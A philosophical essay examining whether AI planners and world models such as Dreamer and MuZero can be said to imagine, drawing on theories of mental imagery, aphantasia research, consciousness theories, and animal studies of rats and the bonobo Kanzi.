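A planner's simulations are all instructive. The robot simulates a broken cup to avoid breaking one, and it stops simulating once it has chosen a push. In 2018, Mahadevan described a related gap between solving problems and creating them. He noted that an agent could play an Atari game forever without getting bored but could not invent a new game. Models such as Genie 3 narrow that gap because they can generate an explorable world from a sentence. But a person writes the sentence and enjoys the result, so it is mainly the person who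 puts the simulation to transcendent use.

Engineers could reward an agent for seeking novelty, and its rollouts might then have little to do with any practical task. What those rollouts could contain would depend on what the agent's world model represents. Someone could start Dreamer's model from an arbitrary state, let it run with no decision to make, and decode the result into a strange but recognisable scene. MuZero's model is less suited to this kind of undirected simulation, because its states need to keep only what matters for the score.

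## Mental imagery, consciousness and intentional control

Researchers can decode a Dreamer rollout into pictures for people to look at, but the agent's own networks use the latent state, not the pictures. Some philosophers would conclude that the agent is not imagining, because they think imagining requires images. Others would require the imaginer to experience the images or to control them.

### Whether imagining needs images

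Aristotle, Descartes and Hume thought that imagination must involve images. Most philosophers now accept that a person can imagine that something is so without picturing it. In *Putting the Image Back in Imagination*, Kind (2001) defended the older view, arguing that a theory based on images best explains three features of imagining: it is directed at something, it is something a person does, and it has a felt quality.

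In *Mental imagery and fiction*, Stokes explains Kind's view that an imaginer uses an image to "capture" the thing imagined, in a similar way to how a painter uses paint to get Bill Clinton onto a canvas. Kind holds that imagining requires some image, but the image need not settle every detail. The same picture of a man on a steep slope can serve for imagining him trudging up or moonwalking down, and someone imagining Clinton doing sums in his head could picture him frowning or taking a shower.

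Stokes replies with cases that no image seems to fit. Nobody can picture elves living forever, and a picture of a car shows a visible car, not an invisible time machine. Stokes also discusses an experiment by Bergen and colleagues in which people identified shapes on a screen after hearing short sentences. After "The mule climbed", they were slower to identify a shape at the top of the screen, apparently because they had already formed an image there without being asked. The effect changed or disappeared in other versions of the experiment, such as those that used figurative language. Stokes concludes that images matter a great deal to reading fiction but are not essential to imagining.

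These examples are persuasive about imagining elves, but a planner simulates pushes and falls, which people can easily picture. Someone could accept all of Stokes's cases and still hold that imagining a falling cup requires a mental image. To apply that requirement to a machine, we need to know what a mental image is.

### Pictures, sentences and latent states

In the 1970s and 1980s, Stephen Kosslyn argued that mental images represent things the way pictures do, and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that they represent things the way sentences do. Bence Nanay's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Mental Imagery*, illustrates the difference with a red apple on a green table. Many parts of a picture of this scene represent parts of the scene, but very few parts of a sentence about it do.

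Kosslyn's side had evidence from reaction times. In mental rotation experiments, people took longer to compare two shapes the further they had to turn one in their minds. When Kosslyn and colleagues had people memorise a map and mentally scan from one landmark to another, they took longer if the landmarks were further apart. Pylyshyn replied that people know longer distances take longer to cross, and might reproduce that delay without having an inner picture. Brain scans later strengthened Kosslyn's case by showing that looking at a triangle and visualising one both produce a roughly triangular pattern of activity in the primary visual cortex. Many researchers now consider the debate over. A survey taken near its end found that researchers with less vivid imagery were more likely to side with Pylyshyn, so some of them may have been generalising from their own minds.

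Hamrick finds similarities to both theories in world models. A model that directly predicts images resembles Kosslyn's account, and one that predicts symbolic facts, such as "block A is on block B", resembles Pylyshyn's. Genie 3's frames are pictures. Dreamer's latent state is harder to classify, because its variables need not correspond to regions of a scene or to separate facts about it. A decoder can turn the state into a picture, but this does not make the state itself pictorial, since software can do the same with a compressed file.

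Guez and colleagues trained a model-free network to play Sokoban. Its activity lines up with the layout of the board, so its format is more picture-like than Dreamer's, but it has no separate world model. A system can therefore have either a picture-like format or an explicit simulator without the other. Langland-Hassan adds that if Pylyshyn was right about people, a machine does not need a pictorial format to have the kind of imagery people have.

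### Nanay's definition

Nanay defines imagery as "perceptual processing that is not triggered by corresponding sensory stimulation". This definition doesn't mention format, and it allows imagery to be unconscious or involuntary. When someone sees a cat's tail behind a picket fence, for example, the visual system fills in the hidden parts. Nanay counts this as imagery because no light from those parts reaches the eye.

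Langland-Hassan suggests that generative AI may meet Nanay's definition, because it generates images with the same networks and weights it first used to recognise them. This does not fit the generative adversarial networks he describes, in which one network generates images and a separate one judges them. It fits Dreamer better, because the same function updates Dreamer's memory during perception and simulation, but the encoder is not used during a rollout. When people visualise a triangle, activity reaches one of the earliest stages of visual processing in the cortex, whereas Dreamer reproduces only the end result of its perception. Nanay's definition does not specify how much of a perceptual system has to take part.

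The case for attributing imagery to MuZero is weaker, because the function that produces its simulated states has no role in processing real observations. Genie 3 generates excellent images, but they are meant to be perceived by someone other than the system itself.

Nanay's definition also covers things that have nothing to do with planning. If a box hides the cup from the camera, Dreamer's memory can still represent the cup, much as the visual system represents the cat's tail. This could be imagery, even though the agent is not simulating any action. Nanay would not call it imagination, though. He holds that imagination is typically voluntary, and that a tune stuck in someone's head is imagery but not imagination. So even if Dreamer's rollouts are imagery, showing that they are imagination takes a further argument.

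Cavedon-Taylor, in *Mental Imagery*, objects to treating imagery as a kind of perception because disorders of imagery would then be disorders of perception. A similar problem arises for robots. If a fault damaged Dreamer's dynamics predictor but not its encoder, a robot using Dreamer could still locate a cup from a camera image, but it could not simulate what would happen to the cup. Engineers would look for the fault in the world model rather than in the robot's vision.

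### Planning without a mind's eye

Some people report a similar combination of normal sight and missing imagery. In 2015 Adam Zeman and colleagues named this condition aphantasia, which *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* describes as absent or markedly reduced mental imagery. Phillips (2025), who has aphantasia, estimates in *Aphantasia reimagined* that it affects 1 to 4 percent of people. Researchers usually identify it with a questionnaire that asks people to visualise scenes, such as a rising sun, and rate each image from "no image at all" to "as vivid as normal vision".

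People with aphantasia do well on tasks that seem to need mental images. In a 2022 study that Phillips discusses, Pounder and colleagues gave people a puzzle with three coloured balls hanging in stockings. Participants had to work out the fewest moves needed to produce a given arrangement, without touching the balls. Most people say they move the balls in their mind's eye. Aphantasic participants were as accurate as the others, though somewhat slower on harder puzzles.

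This is decision-time planning, and if aphantasic people really do it without images, then on Kind's 2001 view they plan without imagining. Someone else who considered the same moves in the same order and reached the same answer would count as imagining if pictures accompanied the moves. This use of "imagining" is reasonable for describing what planning is like for a person, but less useful for explaining how people find the answer.

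However, the images may be present but unconscious. UNSW's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025) reports that when people with aphantasia try to form an image, their primary visual cortex becomes active even though they experience nothing. In a reply, *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery in aphantasia* (Scholz, Monzel and Liu, 2025) argues that this activity should not count as imagery because it lacks the perception-like pattern that imagery usually has. If a perception-like pattern is what matters, Dreamer's simulated states are fairly good candidates for imagery.

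*Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (Speed, Geraerds and McRae, 2025) looked for unconscious simulation in 30 people with aphantasia and 29 without. Participants judged whether one thing was a physical part of another, as horns are part of a bull. For some participants, the wrong pairs were unrelated words, such as "apple" and "cloud", so they could answer by noticing whether the words went together. For others, the wrong pairs were related, such as "banana" and "chimpanzee", which made that shortcut unreliable. In this harder version, ratings of visual properties, such as whether the part appears in people's first image of the object, helped predict how fast participants answered, both with and without aphantasia.

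Speed and colleagues conclude that people with aphantasia can simulate unconsciously while understanding language. The evidence is modest, since the visual ratings explained less than 1 percent of the variation in response times. The researchers also acknowledge that the ratings might reflect unmeasured verbal knowledge.

Phillips proposes that many people with aphantasia lack images of how things look but can still represent where things are and how they move. The usual questionnaire is mostly about vividness, so it would miss this spatial imagery, which the stockings puzzle requires. If Phillips is right, these people do plan with some imagery, and the puzzle does not refute Kind. But spatial imagery is very different from a picture in the mind. A latent state that recorded the positions of the cup and the tray but not their colours would resemble this imagery more closely than a Genie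 3 frame does.

The 2026 Sokoban agent relied on the pictures it generated. But MuZero plays Sokoban without generating any, so planning does not require them.

### Asking a language model how vivid its images are

Psychologists measure how vivid people's mental imagery is by asking them, and researchers can ask a language model the same questions. *Offline World Models as Imagination Networks in Cognitive Agents* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2025) compared the answers of 2,743 people in Florida, Poland and London with those of six versions of the open models Gemma and Llama. One questionnaire covered 32 visual scenes, and the other covered 21 experiences across seven senses.

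Ranjan and Odegaard studied how the ratings were related. If people who vividly picture a sunrise also tend to vividly picture a storm, those two items are linked. They built a network of these links for each group and measured how important each item was within it. They reasoned that these networks reflect an "offline" world model, meaning the background knowledge a person has even when not pursuing a goal.

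On the visual questionnaire, the median correlation in item importance was 0.66 between two human groups and 0.13 between a human group and a language model. The models' items also formed few of the clusters that appeared in the human networks. The 0.66 is somewhat inflated because some of the human groups contained the same people. The separate Florida and Polish groups had a correlation of about 0.60. The highest correlation between a model and a human group was 0.55, but most were much lower, so the patterns of ratings do differ.

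It is much less clear what this difference reveals about the models. Ranjan and Odegaard gave each model 200 personas to imitate a varied population. In different runs, they told it that its imagery was absent, weak, typical or extremely vivid, or told it nothing about its imagery. On a scale from 32 to 160, the models averaged 43 when told they had no imagery and 141 when told it was extremely vivid. An instruction is unlikely to change a model's mental imagery this much, if it has any, so the ratings probably show mainly that the models can play an assigned role.

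The human networks also come from differences between people, while each model's network comes from differences between the roles that one model plays. A model could have a detailed world model but represent poorly which images tend to be vivid in the same person. Another model could learn that pattern from published questionnaires and reproduce it without simulating anything.

Even in people, vividness ratings are a poor guide to inner processing. Phillips notes that they correlate little or not at all with performance on tasks that people are supposed to solve with images. People at least have some experience to report, whereas a language model can draw on the many human descriptions of imagery in its training data whether or not it has any imagery of its own. Tests that change a model's internal activity and look for an effect on its answers are better evidence than its self-reports.

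### Whether imagining has to be experienced

Measuring the format of a system's representations cannot show that the system has the felt quality Kind requires. A robot could simulate a fall in perfect detail without experiencing anything. Such a robot does not imagine if imagining is by definition an experience, but it could still imagine if imagining is a function, such as representing absent events and using them to reason.

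Nanay defends the functional approach to imagery by comparing imagery with perception. People with blindsight, which is caused by damage to the visual cortex, say they cannot see an object in front of them, but the object still affects their behaviour. Psychologists therefore accept that perception can be unconscious, and Nanay sees no reason to set a higher standard for imagery. The argument is convincing about imagery as psychologists study it, but it does not refute someone who uses "imagining" to mean the conscious experience, since that person can call the unconscious process something else. Stokes, for example, leaves room for unconscious imagery but is interested in conscious imagery, because part of a novel's value lies in the experiences it gives its readers.

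If imagination requires conscious experience, a world model is not enough for imagination under any leading theory of consciousness, though these theories differ on what else is needed.

In the 1980s, Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for limited space and becomes available to many specialised systems, such as memory, speech and planning. Dreamer's actor, critic and other prediction networks all have access to its latent state. But the contents of that state don't compete for attention, and the networks that receive it do only a few narrow jobs.

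Higher-order theories, such as David Rosenthal's, hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state. The cup robot represents the cup as fallen, but it does not represent itself as simulating a fall. Hakwan Lau's related theory holds that consciousness requires a mechanism in the brain that distinguishes perception from imagery and random noise. Engineers could train a small network to distinguish Dreamer's encoded states from its predicted ones. Few people would think this addition alone would make the robot conscious, so a defender of such a theory would need to explain what else the mechanism must do.

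In Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, consciousness requires later stages of perception to feed back to earlier ones. Dreamer's memory feeds back to its encoder when there is a camera image, but the encoder is idle during a rollout, so this feedback stops. Anil Seth gives predictive models a central role in consciousness but ties them to the regulation of a living body, which the cup robot does not have. In Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects within a system. A conventional computer therefore has almost no consciousness under this theory, whatever program it runs, and improving the world model would make no difference.

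Some people deny that AI has imagination on the grounds that it is not conscious. The writer Erik Hoel, for instance, compares finding meaning in AI art to seeing a face in a rock carved by wind and rain. Langland-Hassan has two replies. He first asks how Hoel knows that AI systems are not conscious. The systems' statements about themselves don't settle the question, because developers can train a chatbot to give either kind of answer. GPT-4 generated denials that it was conscious, while Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, generated declarations of love for a reporter.

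Langland-Hassan's second reply is that creative work often comes from unconscious processes, as Paul Simon says of his songs. This shows that a creative process need not be conscious while it happens. But Simon is conscious, and he hears the line once it arrives and decides whether to keep it, so his case does not show that a system with no experiences could imagine. To reach that conclusion, Langland-Hassan also needs the functional view of imagining.

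### Who controls the simulation

Kind, in *The Skill of Imagination*, treats imagining as a skill, like juggling or chess. An activity of this kind has three central features:

1. People can do it more or less well.
2. It is under their intentional control.
3. They can improve at it through practice or training.

Kind's examples include the inventor Nikola Tesla, who said he built and operated his machines in his mind before drawing them, and the origami artist Satoshi Kamiya, who pictures a finished figure and mentally unfolds it. Tesla's first deliberate images were blurred but became sharper as he practised every night.

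Planners easily have the first and third features, since some world models predict better than others and training improves them. Kind considers the objection that imaginers get no feedback to learn from, and replies that a trainer could provide it, for example by checking people's answers to mental rotation problems. A planner gets feedback without a trainer, because each real push shows whether its prediction was right.

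Intentional control is harder to establish. A skilled juggler keeps the balls in the air on purpose, while an unskilled one may manage a few throws by luck. Kind borrows another example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a clown trips as clumsy people do, but intentionally. Control does not have to be constant. Kind describes a boy, Sammy, who plays at being chased by a monster and then can't stop imagining it in bed. She compares him to a good skier who briefly loses control, since skiing is still the kind of activity that people can control.

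MuZero has little that resembles this control, because it runs a fixed number of simulations for every move. The 2017 Imagination-based Planner, which has a manager network, and the 2026 Sokoban agent have more, because both learned to regulate their simulations according to how useful those simulations are.

But such regulation is not enough for intentional control. A person's pupils widen in the dark, which is useful and well timed, but nobody widens them on purpose. Kind makes a similar point about pattern recognition, which the perceptual system carries out without the person guiding it. The manager network could likewise start and stop simulations without the agent intending to.

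Intentional control would require the agent to have something like an aim, such as finding out whether a fast push is safe, that determines what it simulates and when it stops. The Sokoban agent comes closer to this than the manager network, because its prediction that a plan will fail works somewhat like a reason to look for another. But it can simulate only to solve the puzzle, whereas Sammy can decide to imagine a monster, give it orange spots, and then change the game. A language-model agent is more flexible than the Sokoban agent, since a user can ask it to simulate a particular action and tell it what the answer is for.

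Someone might object that such an agent only carries out the user's intention. Langland-Hassan compares the agent to an artist working on commission. The comparison works if the agent adopts the request as a goal and chooses its own steps towards it, because a commissioned painter still acts on their own intentions. The origin of a goal cannot be decisive, since people did not choose most of their basic desires either. It matters more whether the agent has lasting goals that it can weigh against a request, and a planner that simply maximises a reward has no such goals.

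Intentions may also determine what an imagining is about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on imagination, many philosophers hold that someone who pictures Elvis Presley is imagining Elvis rather than a perfect impersonator, because Elvis is the one they intend to imagine. This would be a problem for a planner without intentions, since nothing would make its rollout about this cup rather than an identical one. But Daniel Munro and Margot Strohminger argue that an image's causal history sometimes determines what it is about instead. The robot's rollout has a suitable history, because it starts from an encoding of the cup in front of the camera.

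Dustin Stokes and Elliot Paul hold that creativity requires agency. Wind can blow sand into a beautiful pattern, but it is not creative, because it is not an agent responsible for the result. Langland-Hassan replies that AI systems may be agents, and that creativity may not require agency. Calling someone creative is praise, and praising a fluke makes no sense, but a product can be unintended without being a fluke. When someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise because of the tuning. In a similar way, training tunes a network and experience tunes a songwriter. Langland-Hassan quotes Neil Young, who says he stops writing as soon as he starts thinking and begins again when an idea comes "out of nowhere".

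The guitar example shows that a good result can be neither intended nor accidental. Young's case is less helpful to Langland-Hassan, because Young sits down to write, notices when the process is going badly, and stops. He controls when to let ideas come, though not which idea comes next. The manager network has roughly the same control over its simulations, except that Young also has a purpose in exercising it.

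Kind has also suggested that we know other people imagine partly because they can describe how they reached a result, so we may have to wait until machines can explain themselves before judging whether they imagine. Langland-Hassan answers that many artists cannot say where their best ideas come from. He also asked GPT-4 to explain a poem it had written. It gave a confident list of decisions, including an ABAB rhyme scheme, but the poem rhymed AABB. A person might make the same mistake, but the example shows that a fluent explanation can be wrong even about the finished product, which anyone can check.

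## Whether planning by simulation is only optimisation

A sceptic could accept every result about planners so far and still object to calling any of it imagination. On this view, a planner only calculates scores and takes the action with the highest one, and calling this imagination makes arithmetic sound like a mental process.

### Names that assume the answer

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues for naming parts of their programs after the abilities those parts were supposed to explain. He called such names wishful mnemonics. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes the passage in which he calls names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL" a major source of "simple-mindedness in AI programs". A programmer who labels a loop UNDERSTAND has not shown that it understands anything, and may mislead a lot of people,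 "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested giving the loop a meaningless label, such as G0034, and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood.

The planning results don't depend on the system's name. If Weber and colleagues had called their 2017 system a "G0034-augmented agent", it would still have solved far more Sokoban puzzles with a working world model than with one that only returned the current image. This shows that predictions help the agent choose moves, but concluding that the agent imagines requires a further argument that doesn't rely on the name.

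Names also affect how widely people think a machine's abilities apply. According to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, researchers name tests after the skills they hope to measure, and headlines then announce that computers are getting better than humans at reading. Similarly, someone who hears that a program imagines might think it can imagine a holiday, when it can only simulate boxes in a warehouse.

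### Deep Blue and the route finder

If searching a model is enough for imagining, then a lot of ordinary software imagines. Yet few people would say that a chess computer or a route finder has an imagination. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched by examining about 200 million positions per second. A route finder searches a map for the quickest way across town.

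Requiring a learned model would exclude Deep Blue and the route finder, since programmers gave Deep Blue the rules of chess and the route finder is supplied with a map. But it would also exclude AlphaZero, because DeepMind gave it the rules of its games, and not MuZero, which learned its own model and searches in much the same way. It would be strange if only MuZero imagined its next move, since learning affects which mistakes a model contains but not what a search does with it.

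A typical route finder finds a trip without simulating one. It works outward from the driver's location and records the shortest distance it has found to each junction. Two junctions that it examines in succession may be on opposite sides of town, and it never represents a car making the journey. Deep Blue, by contrast, simulated games, because it followed sequences of moves in which each position resulted from the move before.

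If constructive imagining only requires building hypothetical episodes, Deep Blue did a narrow kind of it. This would refute the standard only if we could be sure that Deep Blue did no constructive imagining. Much of our confidence that it didn't probably comes from other senses of "imagining", since nobody supposes that Deep Blue pictured the board or experienced anything.

A harder case is a bank's program that simulates thousands of possible share prices to value a contract. It also builds hypothetical episodes, but if that counts as imagination, the word seems to mean very little. One could exclude the program by also requiring that simulated states stand in for the states a system uses when it perceives and acts. Dreamer meets this condition if its encoded states count as perceptions. The bank's program doesn't seem to meet it, because it has no surroundings to perceive or act in.

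### One cup and three ways to choose

Every planner maximises a score, but planners can do so in different ways. Similarly, a person who wants the quickest way home might choose a route by habit, by measuring a map with a ruler, or by imagining the streets at rush hour. The shared goal therefore doesn't support the sceptic's reply that the differences between planners are only details.

The cup robot can likewise choose between its pushes in three different ways. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the first slow push always moves the cup halfway, so the whole 5 percent risk of a fall comes from the second push.

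With a *stored table*, the robot looks up the entry for "cup at the start" and finds "push slowly". It calculates nothing.

With *dynamic programming*, the robot works backwards from the outcomes and gives every state a value:

Halfway: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 − 1 = 7.5

Start, pushing slowly: 7.5 − 1 = 6.5

Start, pushing fast: 1, as before

With *rollouts*, the robot starts from the cup's actual position and simulates a slow push that moves the cup halfway across, then a second push that moves it onto the tray. In another run, the cup ends up on the floor. After enough runs of both options, the averages are near 6.5 and 1.

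All three methods lead to the same slow pushes, so someone watching the robot could not tell which one it was using. If each slow push subtracted 5 points instead of 1, pushing slowly would be worth 8.5 − 10 = −1.5, and the fast push would be better.

| | Stored table | Dynamic programming | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot does when the cup arrives | Looks up an entry | Calculates a value for every state | Simulates sequences of pushes |
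| What it produces along the way | Nothing | Average values | Particular states, such as a cup on the floor |
| Whether it switches as soon as slow pushes cost more | No | Yes | Yes |

When a task changes, an agent that relies on a stored table makes mistakes until the table is updated. Changing the task can therefore reveal that an agent relies on a table, but it can't distinguish dynamic programming from rollouts, because both use the model. Flexible behaviour is evidence that an agent uses a model, but not that it simulates anything.

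The two methods differ internally. A rollout represents events in the order they would happen, with each state producing the next. If researchers moved the simulated cup to the edge of the table halfway through, the rest of the rollout would change. Dynamic programming gets its 7.5 by averaging over success and failure. It never simulates an episode in which the cup falls, so there is no sequence of events to alter. The methods also scale differently. Ten objects with 20 possible positions each can be arranged in about 10 trillion ways. Basic dynamic programming needs a value for every arrangement, while rollouts deal only with those that might follow from the present one.

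If anything makes the rollouts a case of constructive imagining, these differences do. The rollouts still don't meet everyone's definition. A rollout whose states contain little except expected points, as some of MuZero's may, hardly represents an episode, and Kind's 2001 account would still require an image. The differences can also blur, since MuZero's tree search simulates definite sequences and then passes averages back up the tree. But whether a program produces and uses such sequences is a fact about it that the phrase "maximises a score" leaves out.

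### Neural firings and matrix multiplication

A more radical sceptic would also dismiss the rollouts as mere arithmetic, since a world model is a neural network and computes each simulated fall through a series of multiplications and additions. Buckner discusses critics who dismiss deep learning in this way as "statistics", "linear algebra" or "curve-fitting". He replies that everything the brain does could be described as mere "neural firings". If such a description ruled out imagination, people wouldn't imagine either. Critics therefore have to name something specific that brains can do and networks in principle cannot.

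The reply shows that describing planning as optimisation doesn't rule out imagination, but it gives no reason to think that a planner does imagine. A pocket calculator's work can also be redescribed, as currents in a circuit, and that doesn't suggest that the calculator imagines. We knew that people imagine before we discovered that neurons are responsible, whereas with a planner we start from the arithmetic and have to find out whether it amounts to imagining.

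Buckner's demand is also too strong for this purpose. He is defending deep learning in general, so it makes sense for him to ask what networks could never do. Someone who doubts that the cup robot has imagination only has to show that this robot lacks something imagination requires, even if a later one might have it.

McDermott's complaint applies to philosophers as well as programmers. When Hume credited the imagination with inventing golden cities, he too named a capacity after what it was supposed to explain. Buckner wants to replace such unexplained capacities with particular network designs. Calling one of those designs an imagination module would still be a wishful mnemonic until someone showed what it did, but researchers can at least inspect its workings.

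### Robots that simulate a sitter

Simulation can also be useful where there is no action to optimise. The chair-recognising program that Gan describes first drops an object from various angles to find the positions in which it comes to rest. It then drops its simulated person onto the object in each position, and checks the figure's height, joint angles and points of contact to decide whether it is sitting. The program's designers chose the thresholds to work well on a set of training examples, which was a kind of optimisation. But when the program examines a new object, it runs the simulation to find out what would happen, not to search for the best option.

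The program classified 97 percent of 300 test images correctly, while networks that go by appearance scored below 90 percent on the same images. In physical tests with new objects, it was right 94.4 percent of the time. It had trained on just 30 examples, while one of the networks had needed nearly 10,000. The comparison slightly favours the simulation, because its designers had already programmed in what a chair is for.

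Gan points out that the simulations, like human imagination, can inform a judgment about what is possible, and that they are reliable only when they are consistent with the facts and the laws of physics. But people also use imagination to take someone else's point of view, follow stories and feel something about them. Gan concludes that the word "imagination" is either a metaphor for a functional similarity or a reason to revise our view of what AI systems can do.

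A functional similarity can be more than a metaphor, though. Saying that the program simulates a sitter is a claim about how it works, and implies that it should stop recognising chairs if someone switched off gravity in the simulation. A network that recognises chairs by their appearance has no simulated gravity to switch off. "Imagines" is therefore a fair functional description of this one step in the program.

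It is a poor description of the whole program, for the reason McDermott's critique suggests. Anyone who can imagine sitting on the chair could also imagine standing on it to change a light bulb, but the program cannot simulate that.

It is also unclear how closely the process matches what people do. Gan cites an experiment by Yildirim and colleagues in which people worked out the shape of a partly hidden object. Models based on simulation matched people's speed and accuracy better than models based on image-recognition networks did. But Gan accepts that nobody has shown that people learn to recognise chairs by considering who could sit on them. Most people probably recognise a kitchen chair at a glance, and might simulate someone sitting only when the object is odd, like a tree stump.

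### Rats that reach places by thinking of them

Scientists also attribute parts of imagination to animals, and their evidence is a useful comparison. People need the hippocampus, a part of the brain, to remember and imagine events. A rat's hippocampus contains *place cells*. Each is most active when the rat is in a particular spot, so together they work as a map of its surroundings. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) tested whether rats can deliberately activate the part of the map for a place other than their current location.

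The researchers first had each rat run on a treadmill through a virtual arena, towards a series of tall markers, with a drink at each one. After about 40 minutes, they trained a network to decode the rat's location from its brain activity. Then they disconnected the treadmill, and the display moved the rat to whatever location the network decoded. The rat could now reach a marker only by producing the brain activity associated with places nearer the marker.

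Three of the four rats learned to do this. They took 15.1 seconds on average to reach a marker, compared with 6.9 when running, although the decoding added a few seconds. To check that the rats weren't wandering through the map at random, Lai and colleagues calculated how long the same paths would have taken to reach randomly chosen goals, and the times were much longer. The rats often ran while they did the task, but they kept still in 10 of 161 trials and reached the marker efficiently in all 10.

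In a second task, the rats stayed in the centre of the arena and used the same kind of activity to move a virtual object to a marker and hold it there. They sometimes held the object in place for many seconds while barely moving the treadmill, once for 44 seconds.

Lai and colleagues describe activating a remote place in this way as "a fundamental building block of scenario simulation", which seems right, but it is not yet a scenario. The rats could see the marker and had constant visual feedback on their performance. A follow-up study, *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, rewarded rats for activating a chosen location without any cue. The rats learned to do this, and switched locations when the researchers changed the target. But the activity typically jumped straight to the target, which is more like thinking of the station than imagining the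 walk there.

### Whether replay is planning

Rats produce brain activity that looks more like a rollout. When a rat pauses, its place cells sometimes fire in the order of a route through the environment, compressed into about a tenth of a second. Neuroscientists call this *replay*. Some replayed routes start from where the rat is and correlate with where it goes next, so many researchers have interpreted replay as planning.

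The evidence is disputed. The review *Awake replay* (2025) finds "only marginal evidence" that replay guides a rat's immediate decisions. It favours the view that rats use replay to learn from fictive experience for later use, and to mark memories for storage during sleep. Lai and colleagues add that nobody knows whether rats control what they replay. Similar sequences occur while rats are asleep, which suggests that rats can produce a route without intending to. In Lai and colleagues' own experiment, removing the bursts of activity in which replay usually occurs made no difference to the rats' performance, so the rats didn't depend on replay.

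This dispute closely resembles the distinction between decision-time planning and background planning. If the review is right, a rat that pauses at a junction is doing something more like Dreamer's training than MuZero's search. People may do both. In *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, Eldar, Lièvre and colleagues (2020) start from the view that replay during a task and replay during rest both contribute to flexible choices, and they compare the two by measuring the magnetic fields of people's brains.

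Brains may not usually plan by running through steps. Mattar and Lengyel (2022) write in *Planning in the brain* that the brain's planning algorithms remain largely unknown. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre describes a theory by Kris Jensen and colleagues in which the brain infers a plan much as it infers what it is seeing from partial information. In this theory, the prefrontal cortex uses a goal and some knowledge of what tends to follow what to fill in the gaps, without considering each action. If people plan much of their day this way, their planning is less like a rollout than a chess program's is. So the sceptic can't assume that people plan by simulation while machines only optimise.

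### Kanzi's pretend juice

Whereas replay and place cells involve the representation of absent places, an experiment with Kanzi, a bonobo whom researchers had taught to communicate with symbols, concerns attitude imagining. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) adapted the pretend tea parties that psychologists hold with children. The experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, pretended to empty one cup back into the jug, and asked Kanzi where the juice was.

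*Chimps engage with pretend objects* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) reports that Kanzi pointed to the cup that still held pretend juice in 34 of 50 trials. In a version with a pretend grape and two jars, he was right in 31 of 45. Guessing would produce scores that high less than one time in a hundred, and he got no reward for correct answers. With real juice and real grapes, though, he had been right every time. When Kanzi could choose between a cup of real juice and a cup of pretend juice, he took the real one in 14 of 18 trials, so he apparently didn't believe that the pretend juice was there.

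The biologist Daniel Povinelli told Scientific American, for *Do apes have an imagination?*, that Kanzi may just have noticed which cup the researcher had left alone. The choice between real and pretend juice does not rule this out, because an ape with no idea of pretend juice would also prefer the real thing. Bastos and Krupenye maintain that their three experiments exclude the key alternatives. In Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, the psychologist Paul Harris notes that Kanzi followed other people's pretence, but the study doesn't show that he could produce his own, as two-year-olds routinely do when they drink from empty cups. Kanzi was also a single, unusually trained animal, and he died in 2025, so nobody can test him further.

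### The same standard for machines

A program with two variables could pass the juice test by setting both to "full", setting one to "empty", and reporting the other. Any recent language model could answer the question too. Nobody would conclude that the two-variable program can pretend, which looks like a double standard.

A bonobo's moderate success can be better evidence of pretence than a machine's perfect score, because a test supports an ability by making other explanations less likely, and those explanations depend on who takes it. For Kanzi, they include luck, a mistaken belief that there was real juice, and attention to the wrong cue. For the program, the obvious explanation is that somebody wrote the answer into it, and for a language model it is that the training text contains many descriptions of pretend tea parties. Kanzi is also closely related to humans, who certainly pretend.

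Evidence from inside the system favours machines. For Kanzi, the only evidence is where he pointed. With a planner, researchers can decode a simulated state, change it and see whether the choice changes, as they did when they replaced the 2026 Sokoban agent's pictures with grey frames. Lai and colleagues looked for activity in rats that represents an absent place and serves a goal. The Sokoban agent meets that standard at least as well as the rats do, because it also chains its representations into a sequence. Anyone who credits the rats with a building block of imagination on this evidence has reason to credit the agent with one too.

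The rats also put their maps to new uses, which the planners have not clearly done. They had built the maps by running, and within nine sessions they were using them to move themselves without running, or to move an object. Nobody had prepared their brains for either task. Engineers, by contrast, train a world model's states for simulation from the start, and Qian and colleagues found that general models often do badly when they have to use an unfamiliar simulator. Halina's requirement that insight carry over to new settings points to the same gap. Testing whether machines can put their models to new uses would be fairer than testing whether they can locate pretend juice.

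### Replacing the question or keeping it

All these comparisons assume that imagination is something science could find in an animal or a machine. In *Against imagination*, Nanay argues that it is not. He compares the word to "lily", which is useful in conversation but does not pick out a group that biologists recognise. Ordinary language developed to help people communicate, so there is no reason to expect its words for the mind to match the mind's real components. His objection is not that imaginings are too varied, since mammals are very varied too and "mammal" is still a good scientific category.

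Nanay would replace imagination with mental imagery in his broad sense. But people seem able to imagine that Paris is the capital of Italy without any image. Nanay answers that imagining this differs from supposing it for the sake of argument, because imagining involves elaborating the idea after grasping it. This elaboration can't just be adding further statements, since people also do that when they suppose something in order to derive a contradiction. He concludes that it involves imagery, which may be unconscious. He supports this with evidence that words affect how people recognise shapes within a tenth of a second, which suggests that language and imagery interact very early in the brain's processing.

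On this view, we should ask what imagery a planner has instead of whether it imagines. A Dreamer rollout fits Nanay's analysis rather well, since it starts from a hypothetical action and elaborates it with states like those the agent uses in perception. A language model that only writes out the consequences of a move in sentences would be supposing rather than imagining. But Nanay's argument that all imagining involves imagery depends on how human brains process words, so researchers would have to study separately how a language model processes them.

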